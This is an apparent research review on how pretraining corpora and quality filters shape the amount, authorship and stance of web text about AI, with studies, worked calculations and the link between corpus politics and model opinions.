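Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations. Owners named a role on roughly 2 million personal sites. On 365,000 of these (about 18%), they named one in computing or mathematics, such as developer or programmer, compared with 1.1 million for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. People could name several roles, and the figures count sites rather than text, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how many web authors work in technology.

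Lucy and colleagues then applied ten filters, including the rules that Google DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. These rules are simple checks on length, repetition and symbols, and many teams, including FineWeb's, apply some of them before running any classifier.

| Type of site | Pages removed by the Gopher rules |
|---|---|
| Law | 19% |
| Technology "solutions" | 20% |
| Finance | 20% |
| Online shops | 40% |
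| Women's fashion | 47% |

Sites that sell technology "solutions" fare well under these rules, but no better than those of law firms and financial advisers. All of these sites seem to publish paragraphs. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from heavily filtered groups, such as online shops, and found lists of product names and specifications. Much of the original content had probably been pictures. The rules thus favor businesses that explain themselves in prose, including technology companies.

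Classifiers also favour some topics and writers over others. Lucy and colleagues found that some classifiers behave like topic filters, so they remove more text by people in some occupations than in others. Parmar and colleagues used NVIDIA's quality classifier and found the largest shares of high-quality pages in subjects such as science, health and law. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), an earlier study of a widely used filter, argued that such filtering favours text written by a narrow and powerful part of society.

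There is some evidence of a similar problem with FineWeb-Edu. In Penedo and colleagues' results, the FineWeb-Edu model predicted informal writing less well than the FineWeb model did, especially tweets associated with African American speakers. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on those tweets, and from 99 to 192 on tweets associated with white speakers.

A page's style can change its quality score even when its content stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. Between 6% and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, which is a lot for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text.

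Generous ratings in the training examples may be part of the cause. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages on which the rewriting made a big difference.

A company with professional writers can describe its products in calm, encyclopedic prose more easily than an annoyed customer can describe the products' faults that way. FineWeb-Edu might therefore favour the company's account, even though it removes most advertising. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not cover writing about AI.

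### What newer filters do differently

Some newer pipelines, including Olmo 3's, set the share of each topic separately from quality, so the developer controls how much science or software goes in. Wettig and colleagues tested a similar approach, choosing the mix of topics and formats first and then applying the filter within each group. This raised the average test score of the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection from 54.2% to 56.2%.

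Other teams have split "quality" into separate attributes. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) uses separate classifiers for educational value, science and technology content, and toxicity, because language models rated general quality inconsistently. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) combines the FineWeb-Edu scale with WebOrganizer's topics and formats, and records the level of schooling a text suits.

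*MiniCPM4* (2025) selects the filter's positive examples by first training a model on candidate texts and keeping only those that improve its performance. The selection therefore depends less on anyone's idea of good writing and more on which tests are used to measure performance.

*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) filters single lines instead of whole pages. Its developers had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 documents as clean or as some type of low-quality text, then trained a classifier to label lines at scale. A filter like this might delete "Book a demo today" from a company's article but keep the argument for the product above it. The corpus would then look less promotional but still favour the product just as much.

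None of these scores measures stance. A filter could still change the balance of views, for instance if critics of AI tend to write in a style that scores badly.

### How far this supports the suspicion

Both filters increase the share of science and programming, and DCLM also increases the share of forum discussion. These numbers support the suspicion about subject matter, but they are evidence against the idea that filtering fills a corpus with corporate promotion.

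Wettig and colleagues report the filters' effects on topics and formats separately, so their tables don't show what happens to announcements from technology organizations. If organizations' news has the same share in every topic, multiplying the two percentages gives a rough estimate. Across all four technology topics, such announcements would go from 0.38% of the text (11.1% × 3.4%) to 0.58% with FineWeb-Edu and 0.10% with DCLM. Without Science & Technology, they would go from 0.24% to 0.17% and 0.05%, respectively. The estimated increase with FineWeb-Edu therefore comes from Science & Technology, a category that also includes university biology departments.

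Quality filters may keep marketing that explains how to do something. A software company's guide to automating invoices with AI could count as a tutorial, and tutorials' share of the text grows from 3.6% to 6.7% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and to 5.1% with DCLM.

Wettig and colleagues took their 200 billion tokens from a pool assembled by Li and colleagues. The pool contains only pages crawled before 2023, so almost none of its text was written after ChatGPT's release. People have since used chatbots to write many web pages. A filter trained to recognize GPT-4's answers would probably rate those pages highly, regardless of their claims about AI.

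## How much text about AI exists, who writes it and what it says

Researchers know less about the text on AI in training corpora than about the websites, topics and formats that make up those corpora. Nobody appears to have classified all the documents in a training corpus by their stance on AI. The evidence is a keyword count in one corpus, studies of newspapers and social media, and surveys of the people who might be writing about AI.

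### How much of a corpus mentions AI

To train a model on text with little discussion of AI, Tice and colleagues wrote a blocklist of terms that mark a document for removal and applied it to 500 billion tokens from DCLM. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the data, or 46.5 billion tokens.

That doesn't mean that 9.30% of the text was about AI. A document could match the blocklist in two ways:

- It contained any of 221 terms that were enough on their own. These included fictional machines (Skynet, HAL 9000), AI safety organizations, AI companies such as OpenAI, and technical words such as "transformer", the design behind most language models.
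- It contained a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and also a word from a second set, such as "kills", "dangerous", "extinction" or "goals".

Both rules overcount. A matching document may have nothing to do with real AI, such as a review of *The Terminator*. Judging by the rules, a guide to electrical transformers would also match, as would an advertisement for a robot vacuum cleaner that mentions cleaning goals. The program searched the full text of each document, so long documents were more likely to match, and one match removed all their tokens.

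Tice and colleagues accepted these false alarms to miss as little as possible. They designed the list to catch all 230 of their test documents in which non-human intelligences conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The 9.30% therefore partly reflects a limit they set in advance.

The list can also miss text about AI. A short, cheerful page about an "AI-powered" calendar could go unflagged if it contained none of the 221 terms and no word from the second set. Most words in that set are negative, and pairs that included a word from it caused most of the flags. The count therefore overrepresents frightening and critical text, and it can't show whether web text about AI is mostly positive or negative.

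It is also out of date, since DCLM's crawls stop before 2023. News coverage of AI grew greatly after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that about 1% of Fox News's AI articles and 3.5% of MSN's came from the first six months of the sample, before the release. BuzzFeed, which had already been covering AI, roughly tripled its AI coverage. The share of Wall Street Journal articles on AI-related risks rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026).

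A blocklist run on recent crawls would probably flag more than 9.30%. Scaling the figure up by the growth in newspaper coverage would be wrong, though, because most web pages don't follow current events the way newspapers do.

### How often people meet AI on the web

For the Pew Research Center study *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) tracked about 2.5 million page visits by 900 US adults in March 2025. They searched each page for a long list of AI terms, then trained a model to judge whether AI was central to the page or incidental.

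| | Pages that mention AI | Pages focused on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all visits | 7% | under 0.05% |
| Participants with at least one visit | 93% | 49% |
| Typical number of visits among those participants | 60 | 3 |
| Participants who saw such a page on a news site | 52% | 8% |

Visits to pages that merely mentioned AI outnumbered visits to pages about it by well over 100 to 1. Many of the mentions were in standard page features, such as the link to the company's AI tool in Facebook's sidebar and the AI-generated summaries of customer reviews on Amazon. Participants often saw marketing phrases such as "AI-powered" and "AI-enhanced".

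The 7% is close to the 9.30% from DCLM mostly by coincidence. The first is a share of visits in 2025, the second is a share of tokens from before 2023, and they are based on different lists of terms. Chapekis and colleagues also could not see apps, pages behind a login or text that loads only in a browser. If the gap they found between mentioning AI and discussing it is similar in a corpus, only a small fraction of the 9.30% is text that takes a view on AI.

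Even a small fraction of a pretraining dataset can be a lot of text. FineWeb has 18.5 trillion tokens, and 0.05% of that would be about 9 billion, more than twice the text that Tice and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. This only illustrates the scale, because the 0.05% is a share of visits, which does not translate directly into a share of tokens.

### Which corpora include the years after ChatGPT

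Whether a corpus contains the debate about chatbots depends first on when its crawls end.

| Open corpus | Dates of its web crawls |
|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 |
| DCLM | before 2023 |
| Dolma, first version | January 2020 to early 2023 |
| FineWeb2, for languages other than English | 2013 to April 2024 |
| Dolma 3, used for Olmo 3 | 2013 to late 2024, plus a small crawl to June 2025 |
| FineWeb, latest version | 2013 to June 2025 |
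| Nemotron-CC, version 2.1 | 2013 to June 2025 |

The first *Dolma* (2024) only just reaches the chatbot era, with Reddit posts from 2005 to March 2023. Between September 2024 and June 2025, Ettinger and colleagues crawled scientific, educational and general sites to supplement Common Crawl, but kept only the top 2.83% of that crawl by quality score. *FineWeb2* (2025) draws on the same 96 crawls as the first version of FineWeb.

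*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA added three crawls from spring 2025, then used a language model to rephrase good-quality pages from 110 crawls, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. An article from 2024 could therefore be in the training text both as its author wrote it and as a model paraphrased it.

Crawls from 2023 onwards supply 4.0 trillion of FineWeb's 18.5 trillion tokens, or about 22%, based on the per-crawl counts on its Hugging Face page. The share of text *written* since 2023 must be smaller, because every crawl collects old pages again. *Dated Data* (2024) showed this with Wikipedia articles, whose past versions all have known dates. A crawl from 2023 contained many versions from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama, which also includes an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were older versions. A model trained on RedPajama predicted the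 versions from mid-2019 best.

A model's picture of AI could be out of date partly because a corpus with crawls up to 2025 still contains much writing from when "AI" meant chess programs, recommendation systems and films.

### Pages that AI wrote

AI writes some of the newest text. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran a detection program on them. In the July 2026 sample, the program found significant signs of AI authorship or editing in 10% of all pages and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. Early in 2026 the rate was about 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org and 1% on .edu and .gov. These figures don't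 show what the pages say about AI, since the detector would flag an AI-written essay against chatbots as well as an AI-written sales page for an AI product.

The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how much of a crawl is new. If nearly all AI-written pages date from after ChatGPT's release, and if dated pages are typical, then about 29% of the July 2026 crawl was written after the release (10 ÷ 35). Earlier crawls should contain less. Even at 29%, post-ChatGPT text from the recent crawls in FineWeb would make up only about 6% of the corpus (22% × 29%). Neither assumption is safe, but the result suggests that post-ChatGPT writing is a minor part of even the most current open corpora.

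A different method gives a higher estimate of AI authorship. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for detector errors, including missed AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% on the sites with the most. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 US newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in roughly 9%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found AI use in 4.5% of opinion articles at the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of their news articles.

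### The tone of newspapers and the people they quote

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes an analysis of thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI, up to 2016. The analysis found that reporting was largely optimistic in the earlier decades and more critical and focused on ethics towards the end.

In North America the criticism has since become stronger than elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared the lessons that news stories draw about AI in different regions and found that North American stories disproportionately stress caution. It also found that the region's journalism is more negative in general, including in articles that only touch on AI, and that adjusting for this shrinks much of the difference. Critical American articles about AI may therefore reflect the general negativity of American news as much as any judgement about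 the technology. Whatever the reason for their tone, these articles can still end up in training data. C4's pages came mostly from servers in the United States, so the news in an English corpus probably leans towards caution by world standards.

Studies of whom journalists quote suggest the opposite. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarizes a study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia, and that researchers in Canada found very similar results. The British study dates from 2018, so it describes the period that older corpora cover.

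Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found an even larger imbalance in the New York Times. Of the people quoted in its AI reporting, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. People from the industry also made up 61% of those mentioned, compared with 3.5% from civil society organizations.

Both findings can be true of the same newspaper. A reporter can quote three executives in an article about lawsuits against their companies. Executives also sometimes give warnings, and a count of sources doesn't distinguish these from sales pitches. Quotations do affect which questions an article considers, such as whether a product works or which company will win a race. This kind of industry influence on news is well documented, but the evidence on tone since 2022 suggests that in North America it often doesn't make articles favourable to AI.

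### Press releases, technology sites and research papers

Only one of these studies compares several channels with the same method, and it is limited to the use of language models in health. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected English-language items on this subject from December 2022 to December 2024. It scored each item's emotional tone from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive) with a program that counts emotional words.

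| Channel | Items | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2,254 | neutral on average, and the most negative channel |
| Research press releases | 634 | positive |
| Reddit posts | 12,054 | close to neutral, with the widest range |
| YouTube videos | 3,559 | very positive |
| TikTok videos | 3,272 | very positive |

The median tone became more positive over the two years. News and press releases mentioned risks more often than TikTok and Reddit did, so a neutral tone and attention to risk do not always go together.

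The two most enthusiastic channels are spoken, and an ordinary web crawl saves a page's text but not the words spoken in its videos. Without those two channels, the written record looks much less one-sided. Among the written channels, the press releases, which came from universities, medical centres and government agencies, were clearly positive. The study did not examine announcements from companies, which have at least as strong a reason to be positive about their own products.

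Tone is also only a rough guide to stance. For example, a report that a chatbot helped diagnose a painful disease contains negative words but is good publicity for the chatbot. People may be more hopeful about AI in medicine than about AI in schools or warfare, so the results may not hold for the whole debate.

Specialist technology sites seem closer to the industry than general newspapers are. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that much of the country's AI coverage repeated companies' agendas, for example by announcing new products. The two technology outlets in the sample did this more, and their main topics avoided social issues. The paper cites an earlier analysis of five leading Brazilian technology sites, which each published an average of 50 articles a day, partly to attract visitors from search engines. Reporters working at that pace rely on material from public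 relations agencies. In a corpus where every page counts equally, such sites would have a lot of weight, at least until deduplication and quality filters reduce it. This evidence is from Brazil, but the same commercial pressures exist elsewhere.

Research papers are a large source of technical text about AI, and companies pay for a growing share of them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers grew from less than 2% of the total in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. They also attracted more citations, which may lead other authors to repeat their claims. But most of the papers had no industry funding, and a paper's funding doesn't establish its stance on AI. An abstract typically claims that a method beats earlier methods on some test. Such claims may teach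 a model that AI is improving quickly, but they don't address whether governments should regulate it.

### Critical and fearful writing

AI's critics write for different reasons and in different places. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. They classified each community based on its stated purpose and a sample of its posts. The last column below excludes deleted posts and those with almost no text.

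| Type of community | Communities | Posts | Posts with usable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to AI | 15 | 114,309 | 41,447 |
| In favour of AI | 4 | 35,034 | 14,433 |
| Debate between the two sides | 2 | 16,702 | 8,896 |
| General discussion of AI | 4 | 765,595 | 270,871 |

In communities that exist to take a side on AI, opponents produced almost three times as many usable posts as supporters. The general communities are far bigger than both groups combined. They include forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI, where many members presumably use the products, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those posts were favourable.

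Much of this conflict is about AI-generated images. Two forums about AI art supplied 99% of the usable posts from the pro-AI communities, and forums with "art" or "artist" in their names supplied about 23% of the opponents' posts. Someone who defends image generators on the pro-AI forums may hold any view on whether AI needs regulation.

The posts are also recent. The largest anti-AI forum began in March 2025, two years after the Reddit data in the first version of Dolma ends. Corpora built from older data contain very little writing from this movement and lack most of the reaction against it.

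How much of this writing stays in training data may depend on how rude it is. Zhang and colleagues classified 30.0% of posts in the polarized communities as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. A developer who filters out toxic text would remove the angriest writing on both sides and keep the calmer general discussion. In the general communities, two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies, so the filter would remove more hostility to AI than to its critics there.

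Reddit is a poor guide to Hacker News, whose readers are more technical. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that attitudes to AI are more polarized in technology-centred communities, so Hacker News users may be more divided than enthusiastic.

Fiction and safety writing are harder to measure. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues had 32 entries for fictional machines and 29 for AI safety organizations, but they published no count for either kind of text. They labeled 529 documents by hand to test the list, but these were not a random sample. The team had searched for science-fiction terms and taken articles from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, so it was bound to find many examples of AI behaving badly. It described natural examples of AI behaving well as rare, which fits the common impression that stories and safety papers dwell on machines that go wrong.

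Novelists need something to go wrong in the story, and safety researchers may describe one system's failures in order to make the next one trustworthy, so neither kind of text is simply anti-AI. Both groups of writers often don't discuss AI's economic benefits, or are even optimistic about them.

Copyright disputes have also led authors, artists and publishers to criticize companies for training on their work. This criticism overlaps with the anti-AI art forums, and some of it appears in the newspapers that now refuse crawlers. Counting it would require a separate search for legal and publishing terms, which a blocklist built around dangerous machines does not include.

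### Whether technology workers favour AI more than the public does

Even if technology workers write an outsized share of the web, this skews the text on AI only if their views differ from other people's. Their expectations of what AI will be able to do can differ greatly. In surveys Anthropic published in *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of its responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

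These views come from people who chose to work at an AI company, so they don't represent programmers in general. They also show what these people expect, not what they approve of. Training on many confident predictions could lead a model to predict rapid progress without making its output more favourable to the companies responsible.

Evidence on approval is more mixed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners (researchers and industry professionals) with 212 members of the public.

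| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Against companies training on copyrighted work without explicit consent | 64% | 90% |
| In favour of it | 31% | 4% |
| Strongly believe that AI cannot be creative | 32% | 74% |

The practitioners were far more likely to accept a practice that their field depends on, but most still opposed it. They also rated AI more highly on the question about creativity, which is closer to a question about capability. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, and most respondents lived in Europe. Before the final selection, the practitioners included about twice as many academics as industry staff, so the survey is weak evidence about technology companies.

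They also describe a much larger US survey, in which the Pew Research Center questioned more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 experts who had published on AI in 2024. The experts were significantly more optimistic than the other adults about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. Together, the surveys make it likely that people who build AI view its benefits more favourably than the public does.

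People who build AI disagree about it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They identified three main debates, including whether to slow down or speed up development. Zhang and colleagues cite a poll in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and some of the people building it share that concern.

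An invented example shows how much difference the authors' jobs could make. Suppose 60% of technology workers and 40% of everyone else write favourably about AI:

favourable share = 60% × technology workers' share of the text + 40% × everyone else's share

If technology workers wrote 5% of the text about AI, 41% of it would be favourable. Lucy and colleagues found that 18% of personal sites with a stated role listed a computing or mathematics job. If technology workers wrote that share of the text about AI, 43.6% of it would be favourable, a small rise for such a large over-representation. If they wrote half of the text, 50% of it would be favourable. Technology workers may well write more about AI than about other subjects, but nobody has measured how much more.

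## How the mix of sources could become a default answer

A corpus full of pro-AI writing would tilt a model's answers only if the model learned the writers' opinions along with their facts. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next, whether the text states a fact or an opinion. If a page begins "The new AI rules will", the next word could be "stifle" or "protect", and a model that uses clues about who is writing will predict it better.

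*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author. Type A believed one set of statements, type B believed another, and the third type believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, then had it write new articles. Of these, 31% fitted type A, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only the third type, close to the equal mix in the training data. Halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy.

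The network had therefore learned three sets of opinions and roughly how common each was. It used one set within each article and switched sets between articles.

Real text gives similar results, at least for simple attitudes. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. But reviewers state their attitude more plainly than most people writing about AI do.

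### The mixture formula

If a model learns what each kind of source tends to say, its answers depend on which sources a prompt resembles:

probability of an answer = sum, over all kinds of source, of (weight the prompt gives the source × probability of the answer in that source)

The weights add up to 1. This formula simplifies an equation from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The original equation sums over hidden "concepts" that govern how a document continues, and a kind of source can be one of these concepts.

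The formula is an idealisation. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model matches its training text perfectly and that a simple random process generated each document. Real models match their training text only approximately, real documents are produced in more complicated ways, and the boundaries between sources are blurred. The formula also describes a base model, before post-training has made it write more like an assistant.

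Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus has two kinds of text about AI. Vendor-style text, such as product pages and company blogs, favours AI 80% of the time, and policy reporting favours it 40%. Two users ask for an overall view of AI. One writes "Are AI-powered solutions worth adopting?", which sounds like a vendor's website, so vendor text gets a weight of 0.7. The other writes "Do the benefits of automated decision systems outweigh the harms?", and vendor text gets a weight of 0.2.

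| Prompt | From vendor text | From policy reporting | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-powered solutions" | 0.7 × 80% = 56% | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 68% |
| "Automated decision systems" | 0.2 × 80% = 16% | 0.8 × 40% = 32% | 48% |

The corpus is the same in both rows. Neither user gave an opinion, so both answers would count as the model's default view, but they fall on opposite sides of 50%.

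### Where the weights come from

*CTRL* (2019) describes a language model that makes these weights visible. Its developers labelled each training text with its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. They could then give the model a sentence and calculate which sources it most resembled:

weight of a source ∝ its share of the corpus × how likely the prompt is in that source

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The developers found that using the sources' actual shares of the corpus gave the largest sources too much weight, so they ranked sources as if all were the same size.

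Over-representation would affect a default view through the first factor. Suppose the invented corpus has equal amounts of vendor text and policy reporting, and its builders double the vendor text. The share of favourable answers rises by only about five percentage points for each prompt. For the first prompt, it rises from 68% to 73% as the vendor weight goes from 0.70 to 0.82. For the second, it rises from 48% to 53% as the weight goes from 0.20 to 0.33.

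The second factor is close to zero for most of a corpus. Recipes and football reports hardly ever contain a question about AI regulation, so adding a trillion tokens of them would change the answer very little. The answer depends on the balance among texts that resemble the question, so a corpus in which AI commentary is a tiny fraction can still produce a strong lean. This gives some theoretical support to the earlier guess that the 80% in corpus C, the share of favourable pages among those with a view on AI, matters more than the 4% of the whole corpus.

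Both factors depend on the amount of text, not on how many people wrote it. A company that publishes 200 differently worded versions of an announcement contributes 200 documents, while a critic who writes one essay contributes one. Deliberately repeating a favoured source, as the Pile's developers did, also raises that source's weight. The formula doesn't show how much repeated text influences a real model, which has to be measured.

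### How wording changes the weights

Very small changes to a prompt can alter the weight each source gets. For "Global warming is a lie." the *CTRL* model ranked Reddit's forum for unpopular opinions first and its conspiracy forum second. Without the full stop, the words could be the start of an explanation rather than somebody's finished claim, and the top two were Explain Like I'm Five and the science forum.

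In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They then gave the model common-sense questions with different addresses in front, changing only the apparent source.

| Address before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% |
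| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% |

The effect on models trained without addresses is less clear. When Gao and colleagues put made-up addresses before the questions in ten tests, such a model's average score barely changed (55.7% to 55.8%). Wikipedia's address made that model's writing less toxic, but the reduction was smaller than in the model trained with addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) failed to reproduce the gains that Gao and colleagues reported from training with addresses, and found a benefit only for longer prompts, such as those with five worked examples. Neither study measured the opinions that models express.

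*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues and found that both the prompt's language and the model's country of origin influenced the stance the model took. On issues related to China, language had the larger effect. A question in Chinese resembles different documents from the same question in English, so the formula would predict some difference, but post-training in each language could also cause it. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier findings that models' political answers also change between multiple choice and free response, and when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

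### How a small lean becomes a unanimous answer

In the example so far, the model answers in proportion to its probabilities. If 55% of the probability is on "yes", it would answer yes in about 55 of 100 conversations. But developers can set a model to choose the most likely answer every time. It would then answer yes in all 100, even though 45% of the probability is on "no".

Between these extremes is a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes":

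share of "yes" at temperature T = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Starting from 48% | Starting from 55% | Starting from 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Likeliest answer only | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two invented prompts about AI now get opposite answers every time. Doubling the vendor text moved the second prompt from 48% to 53%, which would now flip its answer from always unfavourable to always favourable. So a small imbalance in the corpus can decide the default view when the split is nearly even, but a prompt that starts at 68% would get the same answer with or without the extra text.

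For questions of fact, choosing the likeliest answer is usually sensible. *CTRL* gives the example of Australia's capital, where a good model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling would sometimes name the wrong city. On a disputed question, however, always choosing the likeliest answer makes the view of a narrow majority of texts look like a consensus.

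A model picks one token at a time, so in practice the most likely first word may lead into a paragraph with arguments on both sides. Many chatbots also decline to take a position on political questions. Therefore, even if a chatbot always gives the same answer, that doesn't show how large the majority in its training text was, or whether there was one.

### The political content of three corpora

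The formula predicts that a model's stances will follow those in its corpus. Nobody has tested this for AI policy, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested it for eight other policy issues. They chose three families of models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap:

- Olmo, with Dolma as its main corpus and Dolmino, a smaller and more heavily filtered mix, for the end of pretraining
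- Falcon2, with RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages
- Pythia, with a deduplicated version of the Pile

For Olmo, the study also examined the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. It first covered Olmo 2 and now focuses on Olmo 3, with very similar results for both.

The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the team drew random samples. For Olmo 2, the samples included about 300,000 documents from Dolma and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora. The team then used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the Dolma sample, 4.2% of documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. Most of the rest were not about politics. Blogs supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents, and established news outlets a larger share of the left-leaning ones, so the type of source and political stance were correlated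 in this corpus.

In a test on news articles, two of the classifiers used for this sorting matched expert labels about 70% of the time, and each missed about half of the left-leaning articles.

Next, the team classified whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. The documents' stance on a policy runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour):

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

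To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They combined six versions of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. Two of the six versions, including a negated one, reverse the statement's meaning, which helps expose a model that simply agrees with everything. The score for each policy gave more weight to statements that a model answered consistently.

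For each pair of a model and a dataset, the model's stances were compared with the dataset's, and the average correlation was 0.87, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern. The pretraining corpora also closely resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 despite their different filters.

### More one-sided data in post-training

Ceron and colleagues published the number of supporting and opposing documents for Olmo 2's data, which gives these stances:

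| Policy | Dolma | Supervised fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded social welfare | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
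| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

The post-training data leans the same way as Dolma on every policy, usually more strongly. For Olmo 3, the supervised fine-tuning data was more one-sided than the pretraining corpora by a statistically significant margin on five of the eight policies (social welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration), and the preference data was on three.

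Some of this probably comes from the way assistants are supposed to talk. Common words in the political part of the fine-tuning data include "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful", which suggests answers that steer users away from prejudice. A classifier would count many of these answers as support for a liberal society. Some policies also have small samples, with only 73 fine-tuning documents for or against a restrictive financial policy.

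The base models mostly leaned the same way as the finished assistants, but only weakly, because their answers often contradicted each other. Ceron and colleagues could not tell whether post-training strengthened the opinions or only made the answers more consistent. Greater consistency alone could make a lean look larger, as a lower sampling temperature does.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

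With these eight policies, a correlation of 0.87 is easy to get, so it isn't strong evidence that the corpus shaped the model. Dolma's text favors four of the policies and opposes the other four. A hypothetical model that completely supported the first four and completely opposed the others would correlate with Dolma at 0.93, despite ignoring every difference in degree. A model can therefore get a high correlation just by taking the same side as the corpus on each policy. Because those sides follow the usual left-right divide, the eight results are closer to one repeated observation than to eight separate tests.

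Even if the eight points were separate, a correlation of 0.87 from so few would be compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.98, by the standard formula.

The similarity of the corpora also makes it hard to test whether training text shapes opinions. If it does, a model should match its own corpus better than one it never saw. But the three families' corpora have almost the same stances, so Olmo should correlate nearly as well with Falcon2's corpus as with its own. The match could also have another cause. For instance, people who write example answers for chatbots may share the politics of people who write for the web. And because language models classified the documents, any political lean those classifiers share with the tested models would inflate the agreement.

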